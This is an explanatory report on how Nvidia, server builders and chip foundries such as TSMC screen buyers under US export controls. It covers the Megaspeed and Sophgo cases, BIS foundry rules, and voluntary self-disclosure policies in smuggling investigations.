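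Nvidia has no sales contract with most of the data centres that run its chips, so it often has to refuse them through the companies that build the servers. In late November 2026, builders including Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to be shipped. The Financial Times reported this, citing three unnamed people, and CNA republished the report as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia declined to comment.

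Server builders presumably obey Nvidia because they will need its next chips. A builder that shipped against Nvidia's wishes might have to wait longer for the next generation while its competitors were already selling it. This gives Nvidia practical control over finished servers that its contracts may not provide, and it can use that control much faster than it could sue.

The halt was a response to BIS's new export rule rather than to anything particular buyers had done. The three people did not know whether it was temporary, because Nvidia and the builders were still working out how to comply. The halt was expensive for Nvidia, which booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although that figure includes some sales in Taiwan and China.

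A halt can also cause a customer to lose financing. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. CNA reports that some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million and that ByteDance might drop the deal. The new rule was meant to restrict that kind of rental, but the halt applied to four entire countries, so it would also have affected customers the rule was not aimed at, such as a Malaysian hospital group waiting for servers.

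### The approved-buyer list

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of companies in Asia that could buy its AI chips. All public information about the list comes from three unnamed people who spoke to the newspaper. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard, and Nvidia did not comment publicly on it at the time.

By this account, Nvidia had spent several months stepping up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Its staff visited customers' data centres, verified their contracts and interviewed end users. More than half of Nvidia's previous customers, especially compute rental providers, failed the first review and came off the list. Those removed can reapply after making changes. The Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing.

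Interviewing end users is the most useful of these checks on rental companies, because a shell company would find it harder to get through an interview than to sign a certificate. If a provider produces a contract with a customer in Jakarta, someone at that customer then has to explain to Nvidia what it is doing with several thousand chips.

Customers may have failed for reasons other than smuggling, so the high failure rate does not mean that half of Nvidia's customers were smugglers. Some may have had a parent company in China, in which case Nvidia needed a licence to supply them, as BIS had reminded sellers on 31 May. Others may have lacked papers or declined to name their own customers. The Next Web notes that the Financial Times did not report how many companies remained on the list. The number of customers is also a poor guide to their share of Nvidia's sales.

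A list's reliability also depends on the people who decide who goes on it. In the Taiwanese case, buyers already had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, and prosecutors allege that employees of Nvidia and Supermicro helped get an order through. GZERO Media reports that the two companies often left inspections to local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell. If the same salespeople conduct the new visits and interviews, the stricter questions may not help much.

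Since November 2026 most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia have also needed a licence. A place on Nvidia's list does not replace it.

### Megaspeed

The best-documented case of a supplier refusing a customer on suspicion involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean compute rental company, but the refusal apparently did not work.

Megaspeed separated from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, in 2023. That November it passed to a new Singaporean owner, and four days later Nvidia appointed it a cloud partner, according to Bloomberg's findings as relayed by Thairath Online. It had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of the year. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) found from trade records that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. Nvidia officials told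 the newspaper that Megaspeed had raised no red flags. The new owner, and orders worth hundreds of times the company's cash, should at least have prompted questions about who was paying.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In September a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes, three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times. There may be an innocent reason for boxed servers, but a buyer could also show them to an inspector and then ship them on. American officials later told Nvidia about their concerns. Megaspeed still obtained roughly another $1 billion of Nvidia technology over the following nine months.

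In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which sets out the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. On 24 June BIS agents checked Megaspeed's premises in Singapore with local police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

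The departments did not explain why Nvidia had acted, but Jensen Huang did when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia had been checking shipments to Megaspeed and came to believe that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the list. This was a sensible use of the power to refuse, because Nvidia could stop supplying Megaspeed even though it could not prove diversion from boxes it had not opened.

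Jensen Huang had a conflict of interest in any decision about Megaspeed, because he had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and did not report it to Nvidia's board. He denies giving her sensitive information and does not believe she was a spy, and China has called the spying accusations groundless.

### How $800 million of hardware got past the block

Deliveries of advanced chips to Megaspeed had stopped by late July 2025. But between October 2025 and February 2026, more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, most of it listed as containing Blackwell chips. The New York Times found these deliveries in shipping records, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued, and Teter said in November 2026 that the "voluntary block" was still in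 place.

Nvidia itself may not have sold Megaspeed the hardware in these shipments. Most of the earlier hardware came from Aivres, a Californian server builder whose Chinese parent, Inspur, has been on the Entity List since 2023. Blocking Nvidia's own sales would not have stopped Aivres from delivering machines containing chips it had already bought. Nvidia could have told Aivres to stop, as it reportedly told Dell and Supermicro a year later, but nothing public shows whether it did.

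The block may also have been too narrow. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether it covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. A list that names only the parent would not stop orders placed by a subsidiary. Or the block may have covered the subsidiaries, but staff ignored it or filled orders they had already accepted. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, so Nvidia's silence makes it hard to judge whether its newer lists would work better.

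Nvidia had few people to enforce the block. Only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. It is also unclear who was in charge. Lawmakers said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but that Teter told them he was not. In *Nvidia shipped over $800 million in AI hardware to blacklisted partner*, Gupta reports that Nvidia now plans to appoint a chief compliance officer who will answer to both Huang and the board. Reporting to the board will matter more than reporting to Huang if the officer needs to block a customer Huang favours.

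Another weakness was secrecy, as Nvidia did not disclose the block until November 2026. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that its staff had visited Megaspeed that week, found no evidence of diversion and confirmed that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud. Nvidia also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not say why. Its statement about the visit may have been accurate, since a company can block a buyer without having found any diversion. But a reseller or bank relying on that statement would not have known that Nvidia no longer trusted Megaspeed enough to sell to it.

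### What investigators have found about Megaspeed

Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation but has announced no charges. GZERO Media mentions an allegation that servers Megaspeed acquired ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

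In February 2025, Singapore's police began their own inquiry into whether companies had made false declarations about where their servers were going. A year later they found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed this offence, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They gave her a stern warning for giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so even a full clearance there would not settle whether anyone broke American law.

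Reuters later examined internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts and transactions involving Nvidia hardware and computing capacity. One entry shows a refundable $2.12 billion deposit from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, for 615 computing systems, according to Эксперт's *Reuters раскрыл связанные с чипами Nvidia сделки Megaspeed на $13,3 млрд*. The records do not show who ultimately used the systems or whether any went to China. But they make it hard to believe that Megaspeed was a small commercial cloud provider, and they suggest that Chinese demand was central to its business. Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company was apparently lawful in many cases before November 2026.

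BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's own block. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The listing also rests on suspicion, but it is official and binds every seller, and BIS will review any licence application with a presumption of denial. Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International and Apex are each named on the list. Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

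### Partners that kept their status

Nvidia blocked Megaspeed although no one there had been charged. By contrast, after prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro in March 2026, Nvidia still listed that company in its partner network on 1 June, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Supermicro had told investors in May that it was continuing to expand its partnership with Nvidia. Warren asked whether Nvidia's audit committee had reviewed the company's export compliance since the indictment.

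There are reasons to treat Supermicro and Megaspeed differently. Supermicro itself faces no charges, and it builds servers for many honest customers, who would have had to find another supplier if Nvidia had cut it off. Megaspeed was a buyer, and refusing to sell to it would disrupt only the orders of Megaspeed's own customers.

But Nvidia also had more to lose by punishing Supermicro, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision. Nvidia could have taken milder steps than expulsion, such as supplying new chips for Supermicro's Southeast Asian orders only if an outside firm carried out inspections, or suspending Supermicro's partner benefits until Nvidia had reviewed its compliance department. Nvidia may have imposed such conditions privately. If it did not, Supermicro, which sold the servers, faced less pressure from Nvidia than a customer under suspicion did.

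Aivres was still an "elite" partner on Nvidia's website in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. From April 2024 to February 2026 it reportedly shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of chips to two companies in Malaysia, one of which was Megaspeed's. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California, despite its parent's listing. In December 2026 Nvidia told Reuters that it was finishing a review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to it, Эксперт reports.

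Nvidia says it strictly follows the Commerce and Treasury departments' lists and avoids prohibited end users, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*. Aivres was not itself on the Entity List, and neither was Megaspeed when Nvidia blocked it. Nvidia therefore went beyond the official lists for Megaspeed but not for Aivres, and it has not published a rule for deciding when to do so.

### The case for and against private lists

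The main complaint about fairness is that Nvidia has not published the criteria for getting back on its approved-buyer list. The Next Web makes this point and adds that a lawful operator may be off the list because of a shareholder it cannot easily explain. The company can reapply, but Nvidia judges the new application too, and there is no known appeal outside Nvidia. The Legal 500 warns that a supplier can cut a customer off with no official notice, and advises companies that depend on one source of advanced chips to plan for it.

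The number of honest companies affected could be large. Suppose Nvidia had 100 customers in the region, 10 of them diverting chips, and its review removed 51. Even if it caught all 10, it would also have removed 41 of the 90 honest companies. Some would get back on the list within weeks. Others might miss a construction deadline or lose a client to a competitor with chips in stock. The Next Web expects some of the lost trade to go to Chinese chipmakers.

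The usual reply is that a seller may choose its customers. If a supplier had to prove its suspicions before refusing a sale, it would have to keep selling to a customer like Megaspeed while it gathered evidence. Nvidia itself also risks a penalty if it ignores a red flag. Publishing every test would help smugglers prepare for them.

This reply is convincing for an ordinary supplier but weaker for Nvidia, because a refused buyer may have no comparable product to turn to, and competition law can limit how a dominant company treats its customers. The Commerce Department's reported role weakens it further, because if officials oversee the list, they can help exclude a company without publishing its name or giving a reason. The Entity List has some safeguards against this. A committee of government departments decides who goes on it, BIS publishes the names, and a listed company can ask for removal.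 But listings come with little published evidence. The notice on Megaspeed, for example, did not specify which products were involved or who was meant to receive them.

Nvidia could meet much of the objection without showing smugglers how to pass its checks. It could publish a list of the documents it requires, tell each rejected company which requirement it failed, and set a deadline for deciding a new application. A rejected company would then know whether it needed to supply a missing electricity contract or replace a shareholder. Most of this would reveal little, since BIS already publishes its red flags. If Nvidia could not give its reasons without exposing an investigation, an outside reviewer bound to secrecy could check them.

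## How chip foundries screen the companies that design chips

Diversion can begin before a chip is made. Nvidia and many other chip companies design processors but use foundries, factories that make chips to their customers' designs, to produce them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co (TSMC). If US rules stop a foundry from supplying a firm, the firm can have a front company place the order. The front company submits the design as its own, tells the foundry that the chip is below the controlled performance limits, and passes the delivered chips to the firm. National Law Review lists foundry production of Chinese-designed chips as one of three ways Chinese companies obtained advanced computing power, along with renting it abroad and diverting finished chips.

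### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, is on the Entity List, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, but they use American technology, so US rules bar them from making chips for Huawei without a licence. The same rules bar them from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China.

In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made. According to Reuters (2025), the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. In October, according to its annual report, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company or gone into that company's product.

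Sophgo denied ever having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*.

In November the Commerce Department went beyond Sophgo and sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without the department first having to write a rule. Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China* (2024) reports that the letter covered AI processors for Chinese customers made with 7-nanometre or more advanced technology. Smaller numbers denote newer processes, which fit more transistors into the same area. TSMC told the affected customers that it would suspend their shipments from 11 November. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

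Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. He also told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China, because it was for AI. If he is right, TSMC would have needed a licence to deliver the dies to Sophgo, whether or not it suspected that Huawei was involved. Its position would therefore differ from that of a server builder that makes a lawful sale and whose products are later diverted.

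In April 2025 two people familiar with the US investigation said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. They based the figure on the maximum fine, which is twice the value of the transactions. Settlements have been much lower relative to transaction value. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of hard drives shipped to Huawei. In June 2026 BIS (2026) announced that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million over about $72 million of shipments to Huawei or its affiliates. As of early December 2026, neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department had announced a settlement or penalty in the Sophgo case.

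### What a foundry can measure for itself

Before 2025, foundries relied heavily on their customers to tell them how powerful a chip would be. In October 2023, BIS had given foundries one technical warning sign, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI processors use. But BIS (2025) concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits.

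A foundry might not be able to check the customer's claim even when it has the design file. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the file, and performance is hard to work out from a design. The foundry may also send its dies to a separate company for packaging, which joins one or more dies, and sometimes memory, into a finished chip. A customer could order a modest die and have the packager combine several into a powerful processor.

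BIS's Foundry Due Diligence Rule, issued in January 2025, therefore relies on facts that are easier to verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and whoever packages the chip knows how many dies went into it. The rule applies to logic chips (those that process data) that are made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below or that have non-planar transistors, a newer three-dimensional type. A foundry or packager that wants to ship one must presume that it is a data-centre chip controlled under code 3A090.a. The company then needs any licence that such a chip would require, unless someone BIS trusts can vouch for the chip.

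| Who vouches for the chip | Who qualifies | What the foundry needs |
|---|---|---|
| An "approved" designer | One of 33 companies on BIS's original list, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple | The designer's own account of the chip's performance |
| An "authorised" designer | A company headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and neither located in nor ultimately owned from Macau or an arms-embargoed country | The designer's account, plus information for quarterly reports to BIS |
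| The foundry | A foundry that packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | Its own attestation that the transistor count is below the limit |
| An approved packager | One of 24 companies on BIS's original list | The packager's attestation that the count is below the limit |

The two designer routes let the foundry accept the designer's word about what a chip is. If the designer says it is a powerful chip covered by 3A090.a, the ordinary licence rules for its destination still apply.

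For the other two routes, the limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, and the total for all the dies in the package is the transistor count.

To become "approved", a designer applies to a committee of government agencies, which considers the designer's ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. Companies headquartered in China cannot be approved because, BIS says, they may face "significant pressure" to mislead foundries.

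"Authorised" designers have not gone through that vetting, so the foundry must report on them to BIS every quarter. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact, and states which controlled or presumptively controlled chips the foundry sold to the designer and how many. The foundry also submits a questionnaire with questions such as whether the designer lacks a website, has a telephone number with another country's code, or shares senior managers with a listed company. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. These questions resemble the checks on chip buyers, and a well-prepared front company could pass many of them. But the reports let BIS compare what different foundries report about the same designer, which no single foundry could do.

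### One order through the test

Suppose that in 2025 a company in Shanghai asked TSMC to make a 7-nanometre processor for video cameras. Each die measures 300 square millimetres, and the process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre.

The process is more advanced than 16 nanometres, so TSMC had to presume that the chip was controlled. The designer's headquarters ruled out both designer routes, which left the transistor count:

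300 × 90 million = 27 billion transistors

If each finished chip contained only one die, it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC could package the chips in Taiwan and attest to the count, or send the dies to an approved packager, such as Taiwan's ASE, which could attest to it instead. Either attestation overcame the presumption, and TSMC could then ship without a licence unless it had another reason to suspect the order.

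If the customer wanted two dies in each package, the transistor count would be 54 billion and TSMC would need a licence. TSMC would also need one to send loose dies to a packager in China, because only packagers on the approved list could attest to the finished product and no Chinese packager was on it. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had used Sophgo as a front company to obtain millions of dies in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC could not have shipped unpackaged dies to Sophgo on Sophgo's word alone.

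A designer in Taiwan could have ordered the 54-billion-transistor version under the same rule. As an authorised designer, it would only have had to tell TSMC that the chip was below the performance limits and supply the information for the quarterly report. A barred Chinese firm therefore had a reason to find or create a front company in Taiwan with local owners on paper, and to keep its own name out of the questionnaire.

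BIS planned to make this harder by phasing out authorised status for companies that had not applied for approval. The original cut-off was 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December. After that date, only a designer that has applied for approval can be authorised, and for no more than 180 days. A company that applies on the last day would keep its status until 29 June 2027. BIS wanted the extra time partly to process applications. If BIS is still slow in 2027, honest designers may lose their status before it decides on their applications.

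### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the routes

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear how far the foundry rule applied outside China, because its worldwide licence requirement depended on a provision of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar complained in his letter that foundries might be free to send advanced dies to designers outside China without the required checks, though he acknowledged that foundries had generally complied anyway. Among other things, he suggested rescinding the Diffusion Rule and writing the foundry requirement into a separate section of the regulations.

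BIS took much the same course in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence for any destination if a foundry or packager ships a 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. It also removes the two transistor-count routes for many designers. According to National Law Review, a designer loses them if it is based, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, in any other country in BIS's Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, including Malaysia, that are newly subject to a licence requirement.

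For example, a design firm in Penang with a German parent can no longer use the routes because it is in Malaysia, nor can a firm in Munich whose parent is Chinese. The Shanghai company in the earlier example would now need a licence even for its single-die camera chip.

Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot become authorised, because Israel is not among the eligible countries. They need approved status to avoid the new worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, and the firm expects immediate disruption for those that do not already have it.

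TSMC responded within days. Reuters' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* cites two people who said the company had ordered affected work at 16 nanometres and below to stop unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers could generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips needed neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. TSMC is evidently looking for front companies in places whose designers can be authorised.

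Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026. Reuters could not verify on what terms they did so. They may have kept their chips under the transistor limit. If so, the older rule allowed Chinese companies to keep making AI processors that the new rule is meant to stop.

The screening affects many companies that have nothing to do with AI data centres. Manufacturers use the 16-nanometre process, which is about a decade old, and its successors to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung told consumer electronics customers they were suspending some shipments. An industry insider expected BIS to license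 phone chips, but only after delays. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC also held shipments for some designers outside China while it reviewed them.

BIS could reduce this burden by approving ordinary phone chips quickly, but it cannot easily restore the old transistor test for them. That test also allowed small AI chips, which may have transistor counts similar to those of phone chips.

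### What a foundry knows that a chip seller does not

In some ways a foundry is better placed than Nvidia to police its customers. TSMC made 12,682 products in 2025 for 534 customers, which is few enough to investigate. It deals with them directly, whereas Nvidia sells to many of its buyers through resellers. A foundry also has the design file for each chip, and its contracts could give it the right to analyse that file.

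Foundry screening can stop a suspicious order before the chips are made. A refused server buyer can try another reseller, but a designer that TSMC turns away has to find another foundry with a sufficiently advanced process, and may have to adapt its design to it. Refusing Chinese customers also costs TSMC relatively little. Mainland China accounted for 11 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 71 per cent for North America, according to Silicon UK.

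But a foundry knows much less than Nvidia does about where its products end up. TSMC warned in its annual report, published in April 2025, that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of the final use and user, as Taipei Times reported. Nvidia can have a buyer's data centre inspected, but when TSMC ships a die, there may be no data centre to inspect yet, and the customer that ordered the die may have no contact with the company that will eventually run it. The transistor test does not identify that company either, because it measures only the chip.

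A custom die's design, however, can identify the customer that ordered it. After TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's processor, the design linked it to one customer, Sophgo. An Nvidia chip in Shenzhen has the same design as thousands sold lawfully, so an investigator needs its serial number or cryptographic key to trace it. To find diverted dies, TSMC could regularly buy suspect Chinese processors, take them apart and compare the dies with its production records. In the Sophgo case, an outside laboratory took the processor apart after TSMC had already made nearly three million matching dies.

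## Working with investigators and prosecutors

Prosecutors who want to convict a smuggler often need evidence from the company that sold the hardware. A supplier may come forward voluntarily, as TSMC did when it told the US and Taiwanese governments about the die in Huawei's processor, or it may wait for a subpoena. Cooperating can reduce a company's penalty for its own violations, but it can also reveal violations that investigators did not know about.

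### What a supplier can provide

Sales records show who bought a machine and where the buyer said it was going. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the use of such records in the case against Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, whom agents arrested in October 2026. The indictment cites a purchase order to a US manufacturer for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showing that they went to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator then wrote in an email that all 27 had gone on to China. It is unclear whether prosecutors got the order from the manufacturer or from Lui's own files. Even if it came from his files, the manufacturer's copy would help them show that it was genuine.

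Serial numbers can also link seized hardware to a sale, unless someone has changed the labels. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used hair dryers to move labels from real servers to replicas, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*. An engineer from the server builder could open a machine to check whether it was real. If so, the engineer could identify it using the chip's cryptographic key, and the company could then look up the sale.

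Suppliers' employees can testify about what a buyer told them. If a salesperson asked about China and the buyer gave a false answer, that testimony can help prosecutors prove that the buyer acted wilfully. Suppliers can also report orders they turned down. Although no hardware shipped, the supplier may still have a false end-user certificate signed by the buyer.

### Help that the law compels

Suppliers tend to describe all their dealings with investigators as cooperation, including those they cannot refuse. By June 2026 Supermicro had received a federal grand jury subpoena for documents about Liaw, the company's co-founder, and others named in the indictment, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also demanded documents about Supermicro's customers, including the one in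 the indictment.

A company that answers a subpoena is obeying the law. It goes further if it explains its records, encourages staff to give interviews or shares the results of its own inquiry. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of this a company has done.

Even the visible facts are sometimes ambiguous. In late June 2026 the Taiwanese authorities detained four Supermicro employees for questioning. Supermicro's *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) denies that there was a raid. It says the company had been giving the authorities information for several months and arranged access to the four employees' desks and devices. Supermicro may have done so out of goodwill, or because it expected a search warrant if it refused.

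Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs was less satisfied. On 12 November 2026 it said Supermicro had given "limited cooperation" to an investigation into false declarations about servers, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*. Supermicro replied that it had volunteered information and engaged with every request. The ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had given it little help on Supermicro, despite repeated requests since September 2025. A supplier worried about a US criminal investigation has reason to be careful about what it tells foreign police, since US prosecutors may eventually see it.

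### Credit from the Justice Department

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own possible violation, made in the hope of a lighter penalty. The Justice Department handles criminal cases and BIS handles civil ones, and each has its own policy on these disclosures.

The Justice Department announced its current policy on 10 March 2026. It covers all corporate crime except antitrust violations and replaces the separate policies of the department's divisions and individual US attorneys' offices, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ National Security Division issues guidance on voluntary self-disclosures* (2026). On 30 March the National Security Division, which prosecutes export-control crimes, confirmed that the policy applied to its cases.

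A company must disclose voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem in good time to get the most credit, which is a presumption that the department will decline to prosecute. Abrams explains in *DOJ confirms new corporate enforcement policy applies to export control and sanctions* that under the division's previous policy, a company that met these conditions could generally expect a non-prosecution agreement with no criminal fine. Prosecutors hold back charges under such an agreement as long as the company keeps certain promises. National Law Review describes a three-part structure under which some disclosures still lead to one.

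The Justice Department's National Security Division wants companies to send disclosures directly to it, according to Steptoe's *DOJ confirms new corporate enforcement policy applies to export control and sanctions*. A company that reports only to BIS generally gets no credit with the Justice Department, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Reaffirms NSD as Gatekeeper for National-Security Disclosures*. A server builder that finds a suspicious sale therefore has to decide early whether the sale might be criminal, often before it knows which of its employees were involved.

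The policy protects the company but not its staff. Prosecutors normally expect a cooperating company to identify the people responsible, so a sales manager who helped a smuggler has good reason to hide it from the compliance department.

### Credit from BIS

BIS revised its rules on disclosures and penalties in September 2024, writing several years of policy memoranda into the EAR (Bureau of Industry and Security (2024)). Disclosing a violation counts in a company's favour, and since 2023 deliberately not disclosing a significant one has counted against it, according to WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. BIS resolves most minor disclosures within 60 days.

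The reduction in the civil penalty depends on how complete and timely the disclosure is and how well the company cooperates. Troutman Pepper Locke (2024) advises that a full and prompt disclosure may remove most or all of the penalty. For low-value violations with few aggravating factors, BIS prefers to make the company improve its compliance programme instead of fining it.

These policies reward a company for reporting its own violations. A supplier that made a lawful sale to a customer who lied may have no violation to report, and so no penalty to reduce. It can still send BIS a tip about the customer, but its reward is mostly goodwill, and it may have to spend a good deal on lawyers while investigators check whether the sale was lawful.

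### What companies have paid

*Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) compares four BIS settlements. The table adds the settlements with Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, and Cadence, a design-software company.

| Company | Disclosed the violation itself? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | Yes | $500,000 |
| Teledyne FLIR (2026) | Yes | $1 million |
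| Exyte (2026) | Yes | $1.5 million, against a maximum of over $5 million |
| Seagate (2023) | No | $300 million |
| Applied Materials (2026) | No | $252.5 million, the maximum |
| Cadence (2025) | Apparently not | More than $140 million, with a guilty plea |

Disclosure explains only part of the very large gap between the companies' fines. Long notes that their conduct also differed in seriousness. Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of chipmaking equipment, so its maximum fine was far larger than Exyte's. Companies may also find it easier to disclose small violations than large ones.

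Exyte's case is a better measure because its penalty can be compared with the maximum it faced. It paid a little under 30 per cent of that maximum, and Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 enforcement agenda takes shape* (2026) attributes at least some of the reduction to the company's disclosure. If a supplier expects the same discount for disclosing, and the maximum fine if it stays silent and BIS finds out, silence costs less in fines on average when the chance of discovery is below about 30 per cent. Some companies might take that risk because BIS has a small enforcement staff.

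A company that stays silent also risks prosecution and the loss of its right to export, and that risk may last a long time. BIS wants Congress to extend the limitation period for violations from five years to ten, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026).

A company that does not come forward can face prosecution and a penalty, as Cadence did. Between 2015 and 2020, it illegally exported chip-design technology to China. In its plea agreement, it admitted that employees had transferred the technology to a Chinese university. According to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, the US government believes the university's supercomputers support simulations of nuclear explosions and other military work. Gerut puts BIS's penalty at $95 million.

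Alvarez & Marsal say the government discovered the failures in two of the cases they review through its own enforcement work, apparently meaning Cadence and Applied Materials, the two corporate settlements they discuss. Under the National Security Division's policy as it stood in July 2025, a company that disclosed, cooperated and fixed the problem would generally have avoided a guilty plea. Cadence might have had to plead guilty even if it had disclosed, because military work was involved, but by not disclosing it lost its best argument against a guilty plea.

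### Three smuggling cases

Three recent US cases show how differently suppliers can be involved. Charges that have not led to a guilty plea remain allegations.

| Case | Hardware and money | Charges | Pleas and sentences by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips exported; ten HPE supercomputers and 50 H200 chips stopped; over $3.89 million received from China | Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen: conspiracy, export violations, smuggling and money-laundering conspiracy. Ho and Raymond: also money laundering | None reported |
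| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips exported or nearly exported; over $50 million received from China | Hsu and his company Hao Global: smuggling and unlawful export. Yuan: conspiracy to violate export law. Gong: conspiracy to smuggle | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, with no sentence reported; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty |
| Georgia, March 2026 | 750 servers ordered for about $170 million, then 500 more; neither order completed | Zheng, Kelly and English: conspiracy to commit smuggling and export violations | None reported |

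Sentences can be far below the 20-year maximum for an export violation. In June 2026, a court in a separate California case sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).

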